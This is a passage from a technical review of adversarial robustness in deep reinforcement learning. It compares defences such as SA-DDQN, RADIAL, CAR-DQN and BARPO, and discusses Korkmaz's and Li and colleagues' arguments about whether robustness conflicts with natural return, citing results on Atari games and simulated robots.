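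Raghunathan and colleagues built a counterexample to one explanation, which was that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In their problem, the input is usually a whole number but occasionally lies a small distance $\epsilon$ to one side of one, and the correct output is always the nearest whole number. The correct function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number, which makes it both accurate and robust.

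Ordinary training looks for a function $f$ with a small squared error on the examples $(x_i,y_i)$. Adversarial training looks for a small error at the worst point near each example:

$$\min_f\;\sum_i\;\max_{\tilde x\in B(x_i)}\big(f(\tilde x)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2$$

Here $B(x_i)$ contains the nearest whole number and the points $\epsilon$ to either side of it. The last term penalises complicated functions. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

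With 40 examples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is right at every whole number, including those missing from the sample. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around each number in the sample, and with so few examples the resulting staircase does badly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, the sample covers all the whole numbers and adversarial training gives the lower error. Adversarial training does harm when examples are few because the robust function is more complicated than the one that suffices for most inputs, so it takes more data to learn. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct function flat, so that the robust answer was also the simple one, adversarial training gave the lower error at every sample size. It also helped on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

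If the cause is a shortage of data, more data should help, even without labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model learns from the labelled examples and then labels more inputs, and the robust model trains on both sets. In the staircase problem, 1,000 unlabelled points removed most of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the gap between ordinary and robust training shrank as the training set grew, and Raghunathan and colleagues cite work in which self-training improved both ordinary and robust accuracy.

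An agent in a simulator can collect as many observations as its designer has time for, so this remedy might suit reinforcement learning well. Zhang and colleagues, whose defence Korkmaz later tested, trained their Atari agents for 6 million frames, while most work on such agents uses 20 million. Korkmaz compares finished agents, so the comparison doesn't show whether longer training would narrow the differences.

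### Two defences for agents that play from pixels

The obvious way to bring adversarial training to agents is to attack them while they learn. Zhang and colleagues found that this can ruin them. A simulated hopper had a natural return of 3,168 after vanilla training and 174 when an attacker altered half of its training observations, and it was no more robust for it. They therefore left the agent's experience alone and added a penalty to the training objective. Korkmaz calls the version for games SA-DDQN, short for state-adversarial double deep Q-network. For each observation $s$ in a batch, it works as follows:

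1. Find the action $a^*$ with the highest estimated value at $s$.
2. Search the perturbation set $B(s)$ for the altered observation $\hat s$ at which another action comes closest to overtaking $a^*$, or overtakes it by the most.
3. Compute the penalty

$$R(s)=\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

4. Adjust the network to reduce the usual Q-learning error plus a small multiple of the penalty.

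The penalty is positive if some allowed disturbance changes the agent's choice, and negative if $a^*$ stays ahead under every allowed disturbance. It cannot fall below $-c$, where $c$ is a small constant, so widening the lead of $a^*$ beyond $c$ does not reduce it further. In the Atari experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, or one shade of grey.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents the other defence, RADIAL. It calculates limits that the network's outputs cannot cross under any allowed disturbance, rather than searching for a harmful observation. To do this, it passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes $2x-y$, where $x$ may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output must lie between $2(0.4)-0.3=0.5$ and $2(0.6)-0.1=1.1$.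 Repeating this up to the last layer gives every action a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$.

If the lower limit of the chosen action $a$ is above the upper limits of all the others, no allowed disturbance can change the choice. RADIAL penalises overlap between these ranges, and weights it by how much a wrong choice would cost:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y D(s,y)\,\max\big(0,\;\overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 D(s,y)\big)\Big],\qquad D(s,y)=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

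For example, suppose the chosen action has a value of 1.0 and a lower limit of 0.8, and another action has a value of 0.6 and an upper limit of 0.9. Then $D=0.4$, the overlap with its margin is $0.9-0.8+0.2=0.3$, and the penalty is 0.12. If the other action were almost as good, with a value of 0.98 and an upper limit of 1.1, the overlap would be about the same but the penalty would be only 0.006. Confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm, so RADIAL penalises it only slightly.

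Both defences work as intended. In the game BankHeist, an ordinary Q-learning agent scored 1,326 points without an attack and 30 under an attack that changed each pixel by one shade. The agent trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues scored 1,238 without the attack and 1,237 with it, and the RADIAL agent scored 1,350 in both cases. In this game, then, the defences lowered the score without an attack only slightly or not at all.

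### Tests with brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the picture in ways that need no knowledge of the agent. The six changes were brightness and contrast together, blur, rotation, a shift by a pixel or two, a slight change of perspective, and the artefacts that image compression leaves behind. Brightness and contrast follow a simple rule, $\hat s=\alpha s+\beta$, applied to every pixel: $\alpha$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. All results are averages over ten runs, given as an impact score:

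$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{score on the normal picture}-\text{score on the altered picture}}{\text{score on the normal picture}-\text{lowest score for the game}}$$

An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

Korkmaz first tested vanilla agents on five games and found them very fragile. In BankHeist, a strong attack computed from the agent's own network left it with 15 points. Raising the brightness and contrast left it with 17, and rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees left it with 2. Korkmaz also estimated how different each altered picture would look to a person, using a standard measure based on the internal activations of image-recognition networks. By this measure, most of the ordinary changes in BankHeist were less visible than the attack, though blur was more visible.

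The comparison with defended agents covers two of the games and uses the same settings. The table gives the impact of each change.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: vanilla | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
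| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures do not show that adversarial training makes agents worse. Nearly all the agents collapsed, whatever their training. In the twelve comparisons with vanilla training, SA-DDQN lost less in five, more in four and the same in three, and where it did worse the difference was below 0.04. The one large difference was in SA-DDQN's favour. Blur in BankHeist barely affected it, while the vanilla agent lost nearly everything. RADIAL did worse than vanilla training more often than it did better, but again by less than 0.04.

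In any case, the table could hardly have shown much harm from the defences, because the vanilla agents had already collapsed under these settings and the defended agents could not have done much worse. A difference can only appear under milder changes that some agents can handle.

Korkmaz ran such tests by varying the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. The claim of a conflict rests on these sweeps. Korkmaz reports that the vanilla agents kept more of their score than the adversarially trained ones over a wide range of strengths. In the text's example, which uses brightness offsets $\beta$ from 3.1 to 20, the adversarially trained agent collapsed while the vanilla agent lost almost nothing. Such a large difference under a mild change is much better evidence than the table. However, the sweeps leave out blur, the change that SA-DDQN had resisted best.

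The sweeps are hard to reconcile in detail with the tests that Oikarinen and colleagues ran, because Korkmaz's text does not name the game in the brightness example. If $\beta$ counts shades of grey from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, an offset of 3.1 is about three times the disturbance that Zhang and colleagues trained against. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 5 shades could also apply that offset, and Oikarinen and colleagues tried attacks of that size. On Pong, agents trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues lost almost every point, which fits a collapse under small offsets, but RADIAL agents lost none. On BankHeist, agents trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues kept 1,130 of their 1,238 points. If such agents collapse on BankHeist at an offset of 4 or 5, either the attack missed a simple and very harmful disturbance or the two teams' agents differed.

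Oikarinen and colleagues never claimed protection against changes of this kind. They list brightness and contrast as future work, and warn that non-experts may read too much into words such as "robustness" and "certified". Korkmaz goes further by claiming that adversarially trained agents cope worse than undefended ones, because an agent could lack protection against brightness changes and still do as well as an undefended one.

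### An explanation from spatial frequency

Korkmaz explains the sweeps by the kind of detail that each disturbance alters. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. For a picture $W$ pixels wide and $H$ high, the strength of each pattern is

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}s(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(ux/W+vy/H)}$$

where $u$ and $v$ count how often the pattern repeats across and down the picture. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges, texture and speckle. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only $F(0,0)$, the average brightness. Korkmaz measured the spectra of the altered pictures and found that the computed attack adds energy at high frequencies, while the ordinary changes affect other parts of the spectrum. Training against the attack would then teach the agent to distrust fine detail and rely on broad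 patterns, which brightness and contrast disturb.

Research on image classifiers supports this account. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training makes classifiers better at handling noise and many kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and changes of contrast. Under the most severe change of contrast, accuracy was 85.66 per cent with ordinary training and 55.29 per cent with adversarial training. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier measurements as showing that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to low-frequency noise, and ordinary ones to nearly everything else. For agents, Korkmaz's 2024 summary of this line of work, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that attacks computed against defended agents concentrate in the lower frequencies.

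The same account may explain the result for blur. Blur removes edges and other fine detail, as *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out, so it should do less harm to a network that has learned not to rely on that detail. SA-DDQN in BankHeist fits this prediction very well, but RADIAL, with an impact of 0.985 in the same game, does not.

Compression and rotation are also hard for the theory to explain. Korkmaz classes both as high-frequency changes, and compression removes fine detail much as blur does. A simple version of the theory therefore predicts that defended agents will cope better with them than vanilla agents, but Korkmaz cites the sweeps of both as evidence against adversarial training. Frequency may explain the results for brightness and contrast, but the results for the other changes seem to need a further explanation.

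### Accurate values against stable choices

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, looks for a cause in the values the network learns. A Q-network estimates the value of every action, including those the agent does not take. Korkmaz calls these estimates counterfactual and argues that robust training corrupts them.

The argument begins with a definition. A value function is $\epsilon$-invariant if no disturbance of size up to $\epsilon$ changes which action has the highest value. Korkmaz then describes a problem with two states at a distance of 1 from each other and these true values:

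| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | $\epsilon/10$ | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Action 1 is slightly better in state 1, and action 2 is clearly better in state 2. The estimates must be linear, so they change at a constant rate along the line from one state to the other. At a fraction $\xi$ of the way from state 1 to state 2 they are

$$Q(\xi,1)=\frac{\epsilon}{10}+\Big(0.8-\frac{\epsilon}{10}\Big)\xi,\qquad Q(\xi,2)=\xi$$

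The two are equal at $\xi=\epsilon/(2+\epsilon)$, which is less than $\epsilon$, so an attacker can push the observation of state 1 past the crossing point and change the action. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the crossing is at 0.024, less than half of $\epsilon$. Any linear function that gives the true values in both states has this weakness, so in this problem no linear function can give exact values and also keep the action invariant under attack.

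Korkmaz next changes the estimates in state 1 to 0.8 for action 1 and 0.7 for action 2. The point where the two actions' estimates are equal is now a third of the way from state 1 to state 2, out of the attacker's reach, and the agent still picks the right action in both states. But the estimate for action 1 in state 1 is now $8/\epsilon$ times its true value, or 160 times when $\epsilon=0.05$.

The proof shows only that *one* invariant function inflates the values, not that every invariant function must. With $\epsilon=0.05$, lowering the estimate for action 2 in state 1 from 0 to $-0.006$ moves the crossing to 0.052, just outside the perturbation range, and leaves the value of the chosen action exact. So some error is unavoidable in this problem, but it can be tiny. The weakness also does little harm, since taking the wrong action in state 1 loses only 0.005.

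A second theorem concerns what training would favour. It again uses two states, but now with three actions. In each state, the true values are 1 for the best action, $\delta$ for the second-best and a slightly smaller $\eta$ for the worst. Korkmaz stretches the network weights of the two actions that are each best in one state, and shrinks those of the third. The next table shows a worked example with a 10 per cent stretch, $\delta=0.10$ and $\eta=0.09$.

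| Action | True value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Second-best | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Worst | 0.09 | 0.099 |

The best action's value is now too high, and the other two actions have swapped rank. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the ordinary Q-learning error rises from 0 to about 0.007, while the robustness penalty, summed over both states, falls by 0.17. The sum of the two, which training minimises, is therefore lower for the distorted values than for the true ones. The *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* gives the full proof that such cases exist in general.

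This theorem uses a penalty without the floor $-c$ that Zhang and colleagues included. In the case above, the true values already put the best action 0.76 ahead under the worst disturbance, so with a small $c$ the penalty is at its floor and inflation cannot lower it further. The true values also make the Q-learning error zero, so they minimise the whole objective. RADIAL's penalty is likewise zero for these values. The theorem therefore describes a simplified defence and is weaker evidence about the two that people use. Those defences still push the values apart in states where the leading actions are closer together, and experiments are needed to show whether this distorts the values much.

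### Forcing the agent to take its second choice

Korkmaz tested the prediction on three Atari games. If an agent's values are accurate, taking its second-ranked action should lower the score less than taking its lowest-ranked one. In the first test, Korkmaz made the agent take its second-ranked action in a share of the states, chosen at random, and let it act normally in the rest. Korkmaz raised the share from none of the states to all of them and recorded the loss of score at each point on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test did the same with the lowest-ranked action. The table gives the average loss over all shares.

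| Game | Forced action | Adversarially trained | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Second-ranked | 0.449 | 0.191 |
| BankHeist | Lowest-ranked | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | Second-ranked | 0.414 | 0.247 |
| RoadRunner | Lowest-ranked | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | Second-ranked | 0.351 | 0.302 |
| Freeway | Lowest-ranked | 0.241 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the adversarially trained agents lost more by taking their second choice than by taking the action they ranked last. The vanilla agents ranked these two actions correctly in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but in Freeway their two losses were too close to tell apart. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training gives random values to the actions not chosen. But random values would make the two losses roughly equal, and here the order is reversed, a stronger effect than either theorem predicts.

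The comparison within each agent is more reliable than the one between agents. A defended agent may follow a different route through the game, where any single mistake does more harm, and that alone would raise its loss. But a different route would not explain why the second choice does more harm than the last.

Korkmaz also found that the adversarially trained agents inflated values, giving their best actions higher values than the vanilla agents did, although both kinds earned similar scores. Tests had similar results for RADIAL and for a newer defence called Optimal Robust Policy, whose designers had proved a theorem pointing the other way. The inflation therefore appears in these games under several defences, but its cause is less certain.

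### Whether distorted values mean worse generalisation

A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest value. Its behaviour doesn't change if every value rises by 10 per cent, or if the values of the second- and third-ranked actions are swapped. This is why the adversarially trained agents in Korkmaz's tests could score about as well as the others in normal play despite having badly ordered values.

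How the agent ranks its other actions matters when it cannot take its first choice, for instance because a motor has jammed or a safety system has blocked the action. The forced-action test imitates this situation, and the vanilla agents have a real advantage in it. The ranking could also matter if a designer retrains the agent for a new task, starting from the old values.

In new conditions, however, the agent computes new values from an unfamiliar observation and takes the action with the highest value. It does not usually fall back on its old second choice. Badly ordered values in familiar states might still be a sign that the network has learned less about the game and will extrapolate poorly. Korkmaz holds a similar view and cites brain scans showing that, when people make decisions, the brain also represents the value of the option not taken. The analogy suggests a hypothesis, but the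 forced-action tests cannot confirm it because they all took place in the unaltered games.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a more direct test of generalisation on three Procgen games, using the usual 200 training levels. Their agents learned with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The table gives natural returns.

| Game | Vanilla, training levels | Vanilla, full range | RADIAL, training levels | RADIAL, full range |
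|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.20 | 26.09 | 28.03 | 26.08 |
| Coinrun | 8.31 | 6.65 | 7.12 | 6.66 |
| Jumper | 8.69 | 4.22 | 6.59 | 3.85 |

RADIAL lowered the return on the training levels in every game. On the full range of levels, it matched vanilla training in two games and fell slightly behind in the third, by less than twice the statistical error. Under an attack of 5 shades per pixel on the full range of Fruitbot levels, the RADIAL agent's return was 25.81 and the vanilla agent's was 8.51. In these games, adversarial training reduced return on familiar levels but almost not at all on unfamiliar ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that it blocks generalisation.

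These results do not refute the hypothesis about values, because PPO does not learn a value for each action and so has no such ranking to distort. A fair test would compare Q-learning agents trained with and without a defence, measuring both how they rank actions by value and their return on new levels. If the agents with the most distorted rankings also lost the most return on new levels, that would directly support Korkmaz's explanation.

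One recent result does come from Q-learning. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trained agents to regulate the voltage in an electricity network, some with attacks on their observations and some without. To the researchers' surprise, the agent trained without attacks learned more slowly and earned the lowest reward. They suggest that the attacks made the other agents explore more by pushing them into difficult situations they would otherwise have rarely met. The reward curves from training support the claim about learning, but they are weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that the policies trained with attacks generalise better. Testing that claim would require operating conditions that none of the agents had met.

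## The view that the conflict comes from training methods and not from the goals

A defence may lower an agent's return because no policy can be both robust and good at the task, or because such a policy exists and training failed to find it. Haoran Li and colleagues at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences argue that training is usually the cause. They prove that, under a condition on the environment, the policy with the highest natural return is also the most robust, and they have built training methods that come closer to it than earlier ones.

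### When the goals themselves conflict

The opposing argument starts from Zhang and colleagues' theorem that an optimal robust policy need not exist when an attacker can alter observations. The earlier example of two look-alike states shows why. Only left earns 1 in the first state, and only right earns 1 in the second. The table gives the worst-case return of four policies when the episode ends after one action.

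| Policy | From the first state | From the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the action that fits the observation | 0 | 0 |

For each state, some policy earns 1, so an optimal robust policy would have to earn 1 from both. No policy can do this, because the attacker can show the agent the same picture in both states. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one, but Zhang and colleagues also show that this can fail under attack. The random policy here is an example, since no deterministic policy earns 0.5 or more from both states.

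If the two states in this example are equally likely, natural and robust return add up to at most 1. A policy that follows its observation has a return of 1 without an attack and 0 under attack, while a policy that ignores it has a return of 0.5 in both cases. The conflict here comes from the goals, so no training method could remove it. How much this matters depends on how often real tasks contain such states.

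### The consistency assumption

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that they are rare. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the true value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Their consistency assumption is

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \hat s\in B(s)$$

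The assumption is that no allowed disturbance changes which action is best, so a perfect player would make the same move on the altered screen as on the original. A disturbance may still fool a trained network.

Under this assumption, the Bellman-optimal policy $\pi^*$ is also an optimal robust policy. The core of the argument is short:

1. The policy $\pi^*$ picks an action that is best for the observation it receives. By the assumption, that action is also best in the true state, so the attacker cannot make $\pi^*$ lose anything.
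2. Take any other policy $\pi$. By altering its observations, the attacker turns it into some other rule for acting in the true states. No such rule can earn more than the highest possible natural return, $V^*(s)$.
3. Therefore, for every policy and every state,

$$\tilde V_{\pi}(s)\;\le\;V^*(s)\;=\;\tilde V_{\pi^*}(s)$$

The published proof is longer and uses a modified Bellman equation, in which the agent acts on the worst observation the attacker can show it. Li and colleagues prove that $Q^*$ solves this equation when the assumption holds. They also show that the usual way of solving such equations, which is to substitute each estimate back in, is not guaranteed to bring the estimates closer together at each step. So the theorem shows that a good robust policy exists but does not give a reliable way to find it.

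### Where the assumption fails

Li and colleagues also find that the assumption can fail only at states within the attacker's reach $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ is discontinuous. They expect such ties and discontinuities to be rare in complex tasks, and estimate that the states where the assumption can fail have a volume of around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state.

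In most continuous environments, ties are too widespread for that estimate, which is right if they occur only at a few isolated points. If $Q^*$ varies smoothly and neighbouring regions have different best actions, the ties form the whole border between the regions. The volume of states within $\epsilon$ of a border is proportional to $\epsilon$. In a ten-dimensional unit cube with a flat border across the middle and $\epsilon=0.01$, 2 per cent of states are within $\epsilon$ of a tie, while $\epsilon^d$ is $10^{-20}$.

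Taken literally, the assumption is even stronger, because it has to hold at every state. In a state space without gaps, a chain of steps shorter than $\epsilon$ connects any two states. Under the assumption, the best action cannot change at any step, so one action would have to be best everywhere. The assumption can therefore hold in a task that requires more than one action only if gaps wider than $\epsilon$ separate the states where different actions are best.

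Atari games plausibly have such gaps between genuine screens. When a ball moves by one pixel, a few pixels change by many shades of grey, so an attacker limited to changing each pixel by one shade cannot turn one genuine screen into the other. A robot that measures angles and speeds has no such gaps, because its readings vary continuously.

Even so, a failure near a tie may do little harm. Suppose that $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states. Between the true state and the false one, the value of the best action can fall by at most $L\epsilon$ and the value of a rival can rise by at most $L\epsilon$. An agent that takes the action that is best in the false state therefore gives up at most $2L\epsilon$ in the true one. Over a whole episode, the Bellman-optimal policy loses at most

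$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 0.002 for one step and 0.2 in total. The total can matter because the small losses from each wrong step add up. For example, if a robot is heading for a pillar that it could pass equally well on either side, an attacker who keeps shifting its apparent position a little could make it veer left, then right, then left again until it hits the pillar.

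The bound is useless where $Q^*$ jumps, such as between the look-alike states or at the edge of a drop. Li and colleagues point out that these jumps take up no volume in the state space, but volume is a poor measure of how often an agent comes near them. A car on a cliff road is near the edge for the whole trip, and an attacker needs only one opportunity to exploit a jump.

The theorem therefore allows a conflict between natural and robust return only where a small observation error changes what the agent should do. In many of those places, the smoothness bound limits the loss. Elsewhere, a policy exists that achieves both kinds of return.

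### Why a small average error is not enough

A change of one shade per pixel ruins the performance of ordinary Q-learning agents, although they are trained to learn the Bellman-optimal policy. If that policy is robust in most states, the agents should be too. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how training measures error.

In a simple example, the states are points on a line of length 1, and the two actions have true values of 1 and 0 everywhere. A learned $Q$ is exact except in 50 intervals, one every 0.02 along the line and each 0.00001 wide, where it gives the worse action a value of 2. The average error in the worse action's value is 0.001, and without an attacker the agent chooses wrongly in 0.05 per cent of states. But every state is within 0.01 of an interval, so an attacker who can shift the observation by 0.01 can make the agent choose wrongly anywhere.

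Limiting the maximum error rules this out. If every estimate is off by less than 0.5, the better action's estimate stays above 0.5 and the worse one's stays below it at every point the attacker can reach. In general, the maximum error must be less than half the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Li and colleagues prove that there is an environment where, for any average error, however small, some $Q$ within that error leaves practically every state open to attack. In the same environment, a small enough maximum error reduces the vulnerable states to a set of size about $2\epsilon$. This is the width one would expect around a single point where the best action changes, so their example contains a small violation of the consistency assumption.

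Nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, so the designer cannot measure the distance to it. Q-learning reduces the Bellman error instead, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$\Big|\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]-Q(s,a)\Big|$$

A small maximum Bellman error guarantees a small maximum distance to $Q^*$, because the distance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error, but a small average error does not. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a gap of 1 between the actions' values, the Bellman error would have to stay below 0.005 everywhere to guarantee the right choice. Few deep networks are likely to achieve this on every input, so the theorem is more useful for guiding training than for setting a target.

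### CAR-DQN

Li and colleagues turned this into a method called CAR-DQN, for consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network. It reduces the quantity

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s'_i,a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big|$$

where $i$ runs over a batch of recorded steps and $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the network. For each step, the method does the following:

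1. Compute the usual Q-learning target from the true next observation.
2. Search the perturbation set for the altered observation whose estimate is furthest from that target.
3. Give the steps with the largest errors the largest weights $\alpha_i$.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum.

SA-DDQN and RADIAL add a penalty that keeps the agent's choice stable. CAR-DQN instead trains the network to give the right value at altered observations too, without a separate penalty.

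The next table compares CAR-DQN with training on the ordinary average error, on four Atari games. The attacker could change each pixel by one shade and used ten search steps to find a harmful change.

| Game | Average error: natural | Average error: attacked | CAR-DQN: natural | CAR-DQN: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 27 | 1,356 | 1,357 |
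| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,230 |

CAR-DQN kept almost all of its return under attack and lost natural return only in Freeway, by less than 2 per cent. Li and colleagues also calculated limits on the network's outputs, which prove that in 95 to 98 per cent of frames no change of one shade per pixel could alter the chosen action. For these games and this very small disturbance, robustness and natural return are compatible.

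Earlier defences had already come close to this in some games, as RADIAL had in BankHeist. CAR-DQN had a clearer advantage in RoadRunner, where it earned 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 with one. With the same kind of search for harmful observations, the method of Zhang and colleagues earned 33,380 without an attack and 20,482 with one.

Most of the robustness in Li and colleagues' method comes from the search over altered observations. In a further experiment, they kept this search but gave every step in the batch equal weight, and the RoadRunner agent still earned 36,760 under attack. The theory suggests targeting the maximum error over all states, but the agent did worse when they trained it only on the single worst step in each batch, earning about 25,000 with or without the attack.

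### Whether this contradicts Korkmaz's proof

Korkmaz's two-state proof and the consistency theorem can both be true, because the proof is about values and the theorem is about actions. In the proof, exact values leave the agent open to attack, and robust values are wrong. But the robust values still lead the agent to the right action in both states, even under attack. Its policy is therefore both Bellman-optimal and robust, which is the kind of policy the theorem shows to exist.

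The distortion in Korkmaz's example comes from requiring estimates to change linearly between the states. If only the two end points are real states, the consistency assumption holds, because they are too far apart for the attacker to make one look like the other. A function with a flat step around each state could then give exact values and be robust, but a linear function has no flat steps. If the points in between are also real states, with values on the line, the best action changes within the attacker's reach of state 1, so the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

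Korkmaz's other theorem shows that a robustness penalty makes distorted values preferable to true ones. This supports the view that training methods cause the conflict, because the theorem concerns the penalty and not the goal. CAR-DQN has no such penalty, and overstating the best action's value increases the error that its training is meant to reduce. Yet Korkmaz also found inflated values under the defence called Optimal Robust Policy, which appears to be CAR-DQN. If it is, training for exact values has not been enough to produce them.

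### Standard and adversarial training on simulated robots

Many agents are trained with policy gradient methods, which learn a policy directly, without estimating a value for every action. These methods estimate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the return, and change the weights in the direction that raises it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares standard training, which raises the natural return, with adversarial training, which raises the return against the strongest adversary that can alter the observations. Under the consistency assumption, the same policy is best for both.

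They trained 17 agents with each method on each of four simulated robots and report results for the median agent. They attacked this agent in six ways, ranging from random noise to attackers trained by reinforcement learning against the finished agent. Each worst-case figure is the agent's lowest average return across the six attacks.

| Robot | Standard: natural | Standard: worst case | Adversarial: natural | Adversarial: worst case |
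|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training greatly improved worst-case performance but cut the natural return by 32 to 72 per cent. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that the return fell because the adversarially trained agents had got stuck at poor policies, not because the goals conflict.

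### How the strongest adversary creates poor stopping points

A policy gradient method stops when no small change in the policy raises the return, even if a larger change would, so it may stop at a poor policy. Li, Lv and colleagues prove that adversarial training approaches such a stopping point, which need not be the best policy. Their proof uses smoothness assumptions that, as they acknowledge, deep networks may not strictly satisfy.

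They show the difficulty in a problem with two states and two actions, where the attacker can make either state look like the other. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances that the agent takes action 1 when it sees state 1 and state 2, respectively. The best policy takes action 1 in both states. Because this policy acts the same whatever it sees, the attacker cannot hurt it, so it is best for both the natural and robust goals. The natural returns, averaged over the two starting states, are as follows.

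| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Natural return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.09 |

Suppose the agent starts with $\alpha=\beta=0$. Standard training can improve the return at every step from there. Raising $\beta$ increases the return up to 0.22, and once $\beta$ passes about 0.78, raising $\alpha$ also increases it, up to 1.03.

Once $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, the agent behaves differently in the two states, so the strongest adversary can block this route by swapping the observations. The agent then takes action 1 in state 1, where it hurts, and not in state 2, where it would help. The agent could give the adversary nothing to exploit by raising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together, but the return then first falls from −0.65 to about −0.94 and does not recover until both chances reach about 0.63. Every small step from the starting point lowers the worst-case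 return, so adversarial training stays there. In a simple problem of this kind, Li, Lv and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at a poor stopping point.

In a larger problem, the adversary lowers the return of fragile policies much more than that of robust ones. If fragile policies lie between a mediocre robust policy and an excellent one, training cannot get from the first to the second. Robustness and return then seem to conflict, even when the best policy is robust and has a high return.

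### BARPO

One way out is to train against a weaker adversary. Li, Lv and colleagues propose BARPO, for bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation. "Bilevel" means that the adversary and the agent each have their own objective, so the adversary need not try to minimise the agent's return. If it does nothing, the method is standard training, and if it minimises the return, the method is adversarial training. In BARPO, the adversary chooses the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most:

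$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent then learns to earn a high return while acting on that false observation. The return against this adversary is never lower than against the strongest one, so the valleys between good policies tend to be shallower.

In the two-state problem, this adversary swaps the observations whenever the agent treats them differently, even when the swap helps the agent. The agent can learn to cope with a swap that always happens. It reaches the best policy by first raising $\alpha$, which now governs its behaviour in state 2, and then raising $\beta$. This is the same uphill path as in standard training, with the roles of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exchanged.

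The full method also adds the standard objective, with a weight that sets how much the adversarial part counts. The table shows the results with and without the standard objective.

| Robot | Adversarial part only: natural | Adversarial part only: worst case | Full BARPO: natural | Full BARPO: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
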